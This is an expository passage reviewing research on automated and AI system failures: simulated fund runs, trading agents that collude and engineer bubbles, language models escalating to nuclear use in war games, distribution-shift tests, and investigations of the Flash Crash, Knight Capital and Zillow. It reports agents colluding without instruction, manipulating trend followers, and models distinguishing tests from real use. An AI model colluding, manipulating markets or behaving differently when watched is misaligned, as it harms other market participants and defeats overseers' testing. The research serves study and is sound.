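| 0.4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.60 | 1.05 |

Whatever the others do, redeeming pays more below 0.5 and staying pays more from about 0.77 upwards. Between those values, the best choice is to do what the others do.

The researchers trained the Q-learning agents in 25 separate rounds of 500,000 plays each. They used DeepSeek's R1-0528 for the language-model investors, made a separate request for each investor's decision and repeated the exercise three times. Both kinds of investor redeemed when the economy was weak and stayed invested when it was strong. When the economy's strength was in the middle range, the Q-learning agents all redeemed if it was below about 0.56 and all stayed invested if it was above that, while some language-model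 investors redeemed and others stayed.

The researchers then added the risk of default. The fund's investments now doubled in value with probability θ and became worthless otherwise. This left the average payments in the table unchanged, so investors who care only about averages should behave as before. The language models did so, but the Q-learning agents redeemed together even when staying would have paid more on average whatever the others did. The Q-learning agents stopped redeeming only when θ reached about 0.85.

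The cause was the way Q-learning agents update their estimates. After each play in which an agent stays, it calculates

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payment

Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody redeems, so that staying is worth 1.6 on average. If an agent's estimate is correct, five defaults in a row reduce it to 0.94, less than the certain payment of 1 for redeeming. The chance that five particular plays all end in default is 1 in 3,125, but 500,000 plays spread over 25 values of θ include about 20,000 at each value. Once its estimate drops below 1, the agent redeems except when it tries staying at random, which it does less and less often as training continues. It therefore receives fewer of the payments that would correct the estimate. Each agent that leaves also makes staying less rewarding for the rest.

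Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. They tested the explanation by making defaults less severe without changing the average payment. When investors recovered 0.75 instead of zero in a default, the value of θ at which the agents stopped redeeming fell by about 20 percentage points.

The language models avoided the run because their instructions included the value of θ and the payment formula, so they could calculate the average directly instead of learning from a series of losses. Real investors don't know the exact chance of a default, and a language model that had to estimate it from past data might make serious mistakes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that language models would avoid a run in a real crisis.

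The split among the language models also complicates the monoculture argument. At θ = 0.55, copies of the same model with the same instructions made different choices because they made different predictions about what the other investors would do. But when the researchers gave each copy its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, they all followed the same kind of rule and redeemed if the estimate was below a threshold. Removing the financial wording from the instructions reduced redemptions in the middle range. Copies of the same model can therefore agree or disagree, depending on the information and wording each receives.

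### Collusion without communication

The Q-learning agents in the fund experiment coordinated on an outcome that was bad for all of them. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that such agents can also coordinate to their own benefit. Their simulated market had a market maker, who set prices, investors who traded at random, and others who ignored news. The Q-learning agents played speculators with private information about an asset's value.

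Competing speculators trade aggressively on their information, which moves the price and reduces one another's profits. A cartel would trade more cautiously and earn more. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports that AI trading agents that never communicated and were never told to collude still earned profits above the competitive level when random trading was light or heavy, but not in between.

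When random trading was light, the agents used the price to enforce cooperation. If one traded aggressively enough to push the price past a certain point, the others traded aggressively too, which made cheating unprofitable. When random trading was heavy, the cause was closer to the hot stove effect: the agents gave up aggressive strategies after a few bad results, including some that would have been profitable. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

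In both cases, prices reflected less of what the speculators knew, and the market became less liquid. Lower liquidity also affects cascades, because the same automated sale then moves the price further, which raises g.

In a second paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the speculators can anticipate how their trades will affect later conditions. The market also includes trend followers, who buy when the price rises and sell when it falls. Suppose good news raises the value of a share from £100 to £102. The planning agents might buy until the price reaches £103, let the trend followers push it to £106, and sell to them before it returns to £102. Goldstein reports that the simulated agents learned to create bubbles this way and then unwind their positions together, causing crash-like reversals. Simpler agents that only reacted to past results did not do this.

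The work has drawn attention beyond economics departments. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presented it to a business audience in October. A month later, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had warned that trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten liquidity. The simulations are not evidence that real firms' agents already do this.

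### The flash-war argument

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's original directive on autonomous weapons, applied similar reasoning to armed forces in his 2018 book *Army of None*. He compared the risk to the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated selling helped drive US share prices down within minutes, and called the military version a "flash war".

He argues that if one side's weapons react faster than people can, the other side has a reason to remove its own people from the decision. Each side also keeps its software secret, so nobody can test the two systems against each other before they meet. One system might then mistake a manoeuvre or a malfunction for an attack and fire. The other side's system would fire back, and the fighting could escalate before commanders understood how it began. No outside authority can suspend a battle the way an exchange can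 suspend trading.

In a RAND war game described in the 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. But this was a single exercise, and its designers could not estimate how likely such escalation would be in a real crisis.

If each automated shot provokes an average of g shots in reply, the cascade formula implies that an exchange dies out when g is below 1 and grows, possibly into a flash war, when g is above 1. A naval gun that only shoots down incoming missiles threatens nobody on the other side, so it adds almost nothing to g. A system that automatically fires at the launcher could add a lot. Weapons also run out of ammunition, and many take hours to move within range, which gives people time to intervene. Scharre's scenario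 is therefore most plausible where opposing forces are already close together and have authorised their systems to attack each other's forces. It could also begin in cyberspace, where distance offers little protection.

### Language models in war games

Rivera and colleagues also put language models in the place of national leaders in a 2024 study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Eight copies of a model each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days. The copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences. The researchers scored each action by its severity. They tested five models from three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

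All five models escalated in some of the games, and most did so even from the neutral start. They tended to build up arms against one another and occasionally used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, which suggests that this training affects how much a model escalates.

In *Human vs. Machine*, also from 2024, Lamparth and colleagues ran a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts, then had language models play the same teams. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts' but could be more aggressive. They also depended on which model was used and whether it first simulated a discussion among the players. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which makes the models poor substitutes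 for particular people.

Two studies from 2025 tested how much the set-up matters. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, Jensen and colleagues gave 400 scenarios to seven models and found that some recommended much more escalation than others. The models also often recommended milder actions for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter substantially reduced escalation throughout an earlier study's war game by making two simple changes that required no technical skill. They concluded that such experiments did not yet justify restricting language models in national security. But the result also means that a careless user could make a model more aggressive without realising it.

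In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London described a more demanding test. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

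At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, and no model surrendered or made full concessions, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. The rules had a large effect here too. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

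Payne gave the models the role of a leader in a severe crisis, with nuclear options available and no advisers or allies to object, so the 95% figure does not estimate what would happen if a government used them. The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is stronger evidence, because it came from comparing the same model under different conditions. An armed force that tested a model only in open-ended games would not have learned how it behaved under a deadline.

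### What a simulation cannot establish

Goldstein argues that people may behave differently in a laboratory than in a real market, but an algorithm can't distinguish the two. He therefore considers experiments on AI agents quite credible as a guide to real markets. This is reasonable for a Q-learning agent, which responds only to its inputs and rewards, but weaker for language models. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports that leading models could often distinguish tests from real use.

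Even an agent that can't tell a simulated market from a real one will behave the same way in both only if it has learned from the same experiences and receives the same inputs. A simulated market has a few kinds of trader, whose habits the researchers chose, whereas a real one has thousands of participants who change their strategies, notice when they are being exploited and sometimes go out of business. Trend followers who repeatedly lost money to planning agents might stop following trends, and the agents would then no longer profit from the bubble.

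A simulation also cannot give the probability of a failure without realistic settings. Collusion appeared at some levels of random trading and not at others, and runs on the fund depended on how much investors lost in a default. To tell which results apply, researchers would need to know what kinds of algorithm real firms use and how those firms trained them. Goldstein notes that the data do not identify which market participants rely on which algorithms. Anand and colleagues want regulators to collect such information. They leave to future research the study of markets that mix Q-learning agents with language models.

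Simulations of war are harder to check against reality than simulations of markets. Researchers can compare a simulated market with millions of real trades, but they have no records of two autonomous forces fighting each other, and very few of leaders deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. Human war games provide some comparison, although their players know that nobody will die. If a model escalates more than the expert players did, it may be more dangerous than a human adviser, or the game setting may simply have affected its choices more than theirs.

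## Tests of trained models under changed conditions

The most direct way to test how a trained model handles unfamiliar conditions is to change the conditions and compare its performance before and after. In late 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force test of this kind on an experimental target-recognition program.

### Recognising targets

The program first performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from a second sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time but reported about 90% confidence. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

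Little else about the test is public. Defense One's account relies on Simpson's remarks and omits the model, the data set, the number of images and the exact score under the original conditions. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed at once, so the result cannot show which change lowered the accuracy. Air Force Times repeated the 25% figure in 2026 as accuracy "in real conditions", but Defense One describes only a change of sensor data. The test is a clear example of a model that was wrong and confident, but a poor basis for estimating how often this happens.

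The Pentagon's Maven system finds and classifies possible targets in satellite, drone and radar data, and US forces used it in the 2026 war with Iran. According to data Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times, which relayed these figures, gives no score for analysts in the same conditions, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the model and how much from images that nobody could read.

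An early Maven algorithm scored higher, at about 80%, a week after its first combat trials began, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. But that algorithm picked out people, vehicles and buildings in video from one type of drone, so the two scores don't show that Maven got worse. The Pentagon does not appear to have published newer figures. The closest recent evidence is an estimate by Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, who told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He gave no test data.

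### Detecting malware as it changes

Cybersecurity allows more systematic tests, because new malware appears constantly and analysts can date it. Steier and colleagues examined standard data sets for detecting network intrusions and malware, and found distribution shift in both. They recommend that operators divide the data into segments and measure how a detector's performance changes over time. Operators can then use the rate of decline to estimate when the detector will need retraining. For example, if a detector starts at 98% accuracy and loses half a percentage point a month, an owner who needs 95% must retrain it after six months.

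They also recommend the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, such as those of file sizes last year and this year. Applied to inputs, the test can give an early warning because nobody needs to know which files were malicious. Like other checks on inputs alone, it misses concept shift.

Careless testing can hide this decay. If developers mix files from all years and split them at random, the detector trains on some files that are newer than those it is tested on. *TESSERACT* (2024) examined this and related biases using 259,230 Android apps spanning more than five years, and reports that the performance of well-known detectors can be up to 50% lower in practice. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) reports that detectors became less accurate, and easier to fool with deliberately altered inputs, as the gap between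 training and test data grew. Retraining on an expanding set of data reduced the loss of resistance to attack but did not eliminate it.

Data can shift between collections as well as over time. Researchers at the Polytechnic of Porto found that Windows malware detectors trained on one collection of files often performed poorly on others (Help Net Security, *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another*, 2026).

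### Predicting the movements of road users

In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) created three shifts between training and test data from about 45,000 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company. They trained models to predict where road users would go next. For each shift, they held out about 15% of the scenes for testing, choosing scenes that were unusual in one particular way rather than a random sample, and trained the models on the rest.

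For the first shift, they set aside the scenes with the most road users that human annotators had judged irrelevant to the car's decisions, then deleted those road users. Ideally, the deletion would not affect the prediction. The second shift used scenes that scored high for safety relevance, such as those where several vehicles were about to cross the car's path. The third used unfamiliar road layouts.

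Each model proposed six possible paths, and the error is the distance between the road user's real final position and the closest of the six. The table compares Wayformer, the most accurate of the four main models overall, with a simple model that received only the car's own past movements.

| Test scenes | Wayformer, familiar scenes | Wayformer, test scenes | Change for Wayformer | Change for the simple model |
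|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 2.31 m | 2.33 m | +0.9% | +1.2% |
| Irrelevant road users deleted | 2.43 m | 2.94 m | +21.3% | +12.3% |
| High safety relevance | 2.11 m | 2.36 m | +11.5% | +3.0% |
| Unfamiliar road layouts | 2.72 m | 2.93 m | +8.0% | −4.6% |

The simple model helps to separate the effect of unfamiliar scenes from that of difficult ones. It never received data on other road users, so deleting them cannot have caused its 12.3% increase. Those scenes must have been harder already, which probably explains part of Wayformer's increase too. The unfamiliar layouts were mostly long, straight roads, and the simple model did better on them than on the busy junctions in its training data. Wayformer did worse on them, which suggests that a model can fail on easy cases if they are unlike those it learned from.

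Distance error is also an incomplete measure of danger. Among scenes with high safety relevance, the share in which Wayformer's predicted path came within 25 centimetres of another road user's real path rose from 5.2% to 6.6%. For AutoBot, the smallest of the four main models, it rose from 2.2% to 3.2%. A buyer who compared only the relative increases would have chosen Wayformer, even though AutoBot still predicted about half as many collisions.

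Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once for each shift, so small differences between models may be due to chance, as they were among the 50 copies of ResNet-50.

### Controlling a simulated power grid

In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a controller that schedules 54 generators on a simulated grid over 24 hours. The grid has 118 buses, which are the points where lines, generators and customers connect, and its demand follows British data. One version learned only to minimise operating costs. A second was also penalised for overloading lines or keeping too little generating capacity in reserve. The researchers tested both versions with the lines' permitted loads cut to 85% of normal, and with demand 15% higher.

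| Conditions | Evaluations with overloaded lines, cost only | Evaluations with overloaded lines, cost and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 6% |
| Permitted line loads cut to 85% | 49% | 16% |
| Demand up 15% | 41% | 9% |

The training objective mattered more than either change in conditions, since the cost-only controller overloaded lines more often in normal conditions than the penalised one did under stress. The penalised controller's overload rate still nearly tripled when the permitted line loads fell, and its schedules cost £3.50 million a day, compared with £1.58 million for the cost-only version. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) also found an advantage in training for more than one goal. With up to four random line disconnections a day, controllers trained on three goals kept a simulated grid running about 24% longer than those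 trained on one.

*ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger failure in models that decide how much power each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost. A neural network trained on typical conditions differed from the best answer by an average of 0.3%. On a heavily loaded version of the same 118-bus grid, the difference was 87%. When the researchers only doubled the spread of demand, the typical model's error doubled or tripled.

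The 87% figure reflects more than heavier demand, because the heavily loaded version also had different operating limits. Most of the models received only the demand as input, so nothing in that input showed that the limits had changed. The failure was therefore partly due to concept shift, which more examples collected under the old limits would not have fixed. Many of the failed schedules also appeared cheaper than the best possible one because they broke the grid's limits, so a test that measured only cost would have counted them as improvements.

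Some controllers handle new faults well. *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026) describes a controller trained on five faults and tested on three others. It stabilised the grid in 7 to 12 seconds after the new faults, about as fast as after some of the training faults. The new faults were in different places but otherwise similar to the old ones, so this is good evidence that the controller can handle a familiar kind of fault in a new location.

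### Does broader training remove the problem?

Research on power grids offers mixed evidence on whether training on a wider range of situations reduces these failures. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026) trained models on grids with 30, 57 and 118 buses and tested them on an unseen grid with 500. Training on several grids did not close the gap in performance. Randomly removing lines and generators during training, as happens in an outage, made the results worse.

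*A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its system has two trained parts, one that encodes the grid and one that reasons about it. The system fulfilled 93% to 100% of requests on grids that only one part had trained on, and 82% on grids that were new to both. Disconnecting one or two lines beforehand barely changed these rates. The transfer to new grids is useful, but an 18% failure rate would still be far too high for a system that acted alone.

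Results for controllers are also mixed. *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (2026) moved battery controllers between a 34-bus grid and a 69-bus grid. In both directions, performance dropped substantially and voltages went outside their limits more often. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), a controller trained on a small grid kept a much larger one running for all 200 steps of each test. The paper attributes this to the controller's layered design, but a version without the layers or the safety check also lasted all 200 steps, with almost the same peak load on the lines. The test may therefore have been too easy to show a difference between them.

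Another remedy is to train on more data from the same conditions. When Liu and colleagues increased their training set from 1,000 examples to 35,000, their neural networks generally became more accurate but still did not reliably stay within the grid's limits. These tests used familiar conditions, so they do not show whether the extra data would have helped on the heavily loaded grid.

None of these grid studies tested a general-purpose model trained on huge amounts of text or images. The Air Force's 2025 DASH-2 trial may have come closer, though accounts of it don't identify the models. Seven teams had two weeks to build AI tools that matched aircraft and weapons to targets. The tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). But some of the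 plans would not have worked, such as one that relied on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

Errors like this are hard to spot because the rest of the plan looks reasonable. Checking for them also reduces the advantage of speed. If an officer needed two minutes per plan, checking all ten would take longer than the staff took to write their three. An earlier trial in the same series reportedly made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes, so the errors may be due more to the rushed development than to a limit of the technology. No one can say whether broader training would have prevented them without knowing how the teams trained their tools.

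### The choice of test and the missing authority

The same model can produce very different test results depending on what the tester changes. The models that Liu and colleagues tested would have looked far more robust if the researchers had widened only the spread of demand. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes three ways to alter the sensor readings that a grid controller receives without changing the simulated grid itself. One introduces random errors, such as missing measurements, which last half an hour on average. Another alters the readings at every step to make the controller's best action look less attractive, but keeps each reading within 10% of its true value, so a grid's usual error checks may miss the change. The third learns when an attack will do the most harm. None of these tests can give the failure rate in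 use, which depends on how often sensors fail and whether anyone attacks them.

Testers also have to leave out most possible failures. *UNION* (2026) tested a trained model on four grids, with 20 line outages and up to 10 generator outages per grid, and 1,000 levels of demand per outage. The paper states that this is not an exhaustive security assessment. Each test removed only one line or generator, whereas large blackouts often involve several failures in succession.

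Once testers have identified a danger, they can train a model to handle it. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), an attacker disconnected one critical line and caused a blackout on a grid run by a standard controller, while a controller trained against such attacks kept the grid running. But the second controller was tested on the same kind of attack it had been trained on, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle dangers that nobody thought to include.

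Most of the tested models also had no real authority. Navarro and colleagues' models made predictions about recorded traffic, in which other drivers could not brake or swerve in response to a mistake. Liu and colleagues scored each decision separately, so one bad schedule could not make the next decision harder. Pan and colleagues did let their controller act repeatedly, with its actions affecting later conditions, but on a simulated grid with simplified physics and no human operators. They warn that good results there do not guarantee safe operation of a real power system.

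## Investigated failures in automated trading

Trading programs have controlled real trades for decades, unlike most of the models in those tests, and exchanges log every trade, so investigators can reconstruct a failure almost second by second. The two best-documented cases, the Flash Crash of 2010 and Knight Capital's losses in 2012, came from hand-written rules. The property company Zillow's losses in 2021 involved a trained model, but there is less public evidence about them.

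### The Flash Crash minute by minute

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the US futures regulator (CFTC) and the US securities regulator (SEC).

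Bad news about European government debt had already pulled the Dow down about 2.5% by 2:30 p.m. Eastern time. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and was then worth about $55,000. Buy orders waiting there had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. Officials identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times summary of the findings. Its program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that accounted for price and time as well as volume, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

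The 9% rule worked only if heavy trading meant that plenty of investors wanted to buy. On May 6, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. Between 2:41 and 2:44, they traded nearly 140,000 contracts while reducing their holdings by about 2,000. Nine percent of that volume is about 12,600 contracts, so the rule called for thousands of further sales in response to their trading alone, even though as a group they were selling more than they bought. The program's own sales also added to the volume that set the pace of its next sales.

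| Eastern time | Events in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The mutual fund company's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have accumulated about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them, and the price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7% |
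| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes its sale |

The exchange's software paused trading under a fixed rule. Many investors leave stop orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level, and these sales can lower the price enough to trigger more. The software halts trading if these orders would move the E-mini's price more than six index points, or about 0.6%, from its reference level. Traders can then enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place until an auction sets a new price.

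The program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, or roughly 2,600 a minute. After the pause it sold the remaining 40,000 in less than six minutes, at more than 7,000 a minute, while the price was rising. The volume of selling therefore cannot explain the crash by itself, and the shortage of buyers must be part of the explanation. The pause probably gave buyers time to return, but a single case is not enough to establish what the price would have done without it.

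### How sensible pauses removed the buyers

The fall spread to shares when arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares or funds. At about 2:45, the sudden drop crossed preset limits in many firms' trading systems, and the systems stopped automatically so that staff could assess the situation.

According to the regulators' executive summary, firms wondered whether their price data were wrong and whether exchanges would later cancel some trades, leaving them with unwanted holdings. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about and that their strategies were not designed to handle. Several went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so they could keep up with only some of the shares they usually traded.

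Each firm had a good reason to stop trading, but together they removed most of the buyers for some shares. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at stub quotes, placeholder offers that dealers post far from the market price because they must always quote a price. Some shares sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, were at least 60% away from that price, and the exchanges cancelled them.

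These limits were hand-written, but the monoculture Danielsson warns of could do the same damage. If the models all stopped trading at once, they would remove buyers from the market even if none of them sold anything.

### The dispute over the cause

In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) said that "there was no one culprit". But the regulators treated the large automated sale as the trigger. CME Group (2010), which ran the E-mini market, objected, pointing out that the sale made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes when prices fell fastest, and that more than half of it took place while prices were rising.

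These figures are compatible with the official account. The program based its pace on the previous minute's volume, so its share of trading dropped below 9% whenever volume was growing. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, its share would be 4.5%.

Share of volume is also a poor measure of selling pressure when traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. The regulators calculated that between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their positions sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while investors adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The program accounted for 35,000 of the sales. Without it, and if nobody else had behaved differently, investors would have sold about 45,000 contracts and bought about 50,000. CME Group also had an interest in how the crash was explained, since it began in CME's own market.

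High-frequency traders were the other main suspects. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined confidential records of every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before, and identified 16 high-frequency accounts among more than 15,000. They later reported in the *Journal of Finance* that these accounts tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, and that this pattern did not change during the crash. The 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

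In a 2014 draft of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues went further, writing that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash, though they did not cause it. When only a few contracts remained at the best price, these traders tended to take them just before the price moved, which left slower dealers with losses and less reason to stay in the market. The same trading that speeds up small price changes on calm days made a large fall worse on May 6.

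A firm that checked its program's behaviour that day might therefore have found it normal. The program's usual behaviour had a different effect because the market had changed. Outside researchers cannot easily check the paper's finding because the data are confidential, and the finding does not independently confirm the official report, which drew on the paper's early results.

Five years later, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home near London. He had practised spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel, to mislead other traders. His program kept four to six very large sell orders a few steps above the best price and moved them whenever the market moved, so that almost none would trade. CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) says that on May 6, the program changed its orders more than 81,000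 times, while only 81 contracts traded. At times, the orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the E-mini market.

Sarao admitted to contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, but not to causing the crash. He made about $879,000 on the day of the crash, according to BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after what prosecutors called extraordinary cooperation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

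Sarao's program cancelled his orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, which makes them less likely to have been the main cause. A separate study also titled *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) found it "highly unlikely" that his spoofing could have caused the crash and supported the official account, according to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*.

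Neither Sarao nor the mutual fund company could produce a crash alone. Sarao admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 11 other days, and the company had already made a sale of similar size, but neither had caused a comparable crash. The best-supported explanation is that a very fast sale came when the market was already short of buyers, and spoofing may have contributed to the shortage. Spoofing would also threaten trained models that use the order book as input, since a false order looks the same as a real one until the trader cancels it.

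### Knight Capital's forgotten code

The cause of Knight Capital's failure is much less disputed. Knight, a broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to exchanges, made millions of unwanted trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back nine years.

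Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones. An old function called Power Peg did this too, and a counter stopped it once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, its programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

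In July 2012, Knight was preparing for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. Its programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting in each order, that had once switched on old code called Power Peg. They intended to delete Power Peg so that the flag would activate the new function. But a technician copied the new code to only seven of the order router's eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

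On the morning of August 1, the seven updated servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders that customers no longer needed. The 212 customer orders that server received led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

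From about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". These e-mails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and employees generally did not read them.

Knight's first attempts to fix the problem made it worse. While the router was still trading, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Orders with the reused flag kept arriving, so those servers began running Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

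Knight's financial limits could not stop the orders either. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block trading. Its main monitoring tool relied on someone watching the screen, did not display the limits and fell behind when volume was high.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying most of the findings (SEC, 2013). The SEC's order is still strong evidence of how the failure happened because it identifies the code, the server and the sequence of changes.

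The missing safeguards matter equally for trained and hand-written systems. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This check would catch a router that buys far more than customers ordered, however it makes its decisions. The failed repair also matters for firms that plan to restore an earlier version if a new model fails, because the earlier version may no longer work with the software around it.

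Knight had an earlier, smaller failure caused by data rather than code. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate prices the following Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but, as the SEC noted, did not broadly consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders. A trained model given the same test data could have made the same mistake.

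### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, a US property website, uses a trained model called the Zestimate to value homes from past sales and property records. In 2018, it started Zillow Offers, which bought homes directly from owners, repaired them and resold them. In 2021, it began using the Zestimate as its opening offer for some homes. Employees reviewed prices before Zillow committed to buying, so the model had less control than Knight's router.

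In November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying programme and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million for the third quarter, during which it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. Rich Barton, the chief executive, blamed the difficulty of predicting prices three to six months ahead. House prices had risen unusually fast earlier in the pandemic, and their growth slowed while Zillow held thousands of homes. This was a form of concept shift, because the same house in the same street now had a different resale price.

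A model can also lose money on purchases even if its valuations are right on average, because owners decide which offers to accept. Suppose Zillow makes offers on 100 homes that are each worth $300,000. It values half of them 5% too high and half 5% too low, so its average error is zero. If all 50 owners who receive high offers accept, but only 10 of the others do, Zillow buys 60 homes and overpays by an average of

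(50 × $15,000 − 10 × $15,000)/60 = $10,000

A test on all 100 homes would not reveal this bias, because it appears only when owners respond to the offers. The economists Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos and colleagues found that such companies concentrated on homes that were easy to value, where an owner's extra knowledge matters less. This suggests the companies took the problem seriously, but it does not show how much of Zillow's loss the bias caused.

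Management decisions probably mattered too. In a lawsuit, shareholders alleged that Zillow's managers wanted to catch up with a larger competitor, Opendoor, and added money to the prices its models produced to buy more homes. If so, part of the overpayment came from people overriding the model. Zillow also bought homes faster than it could repair them, and paused new purchases in October 2021 because of the backlog. Holding homes longer meant Zillow had to forecast their prices further ahead.

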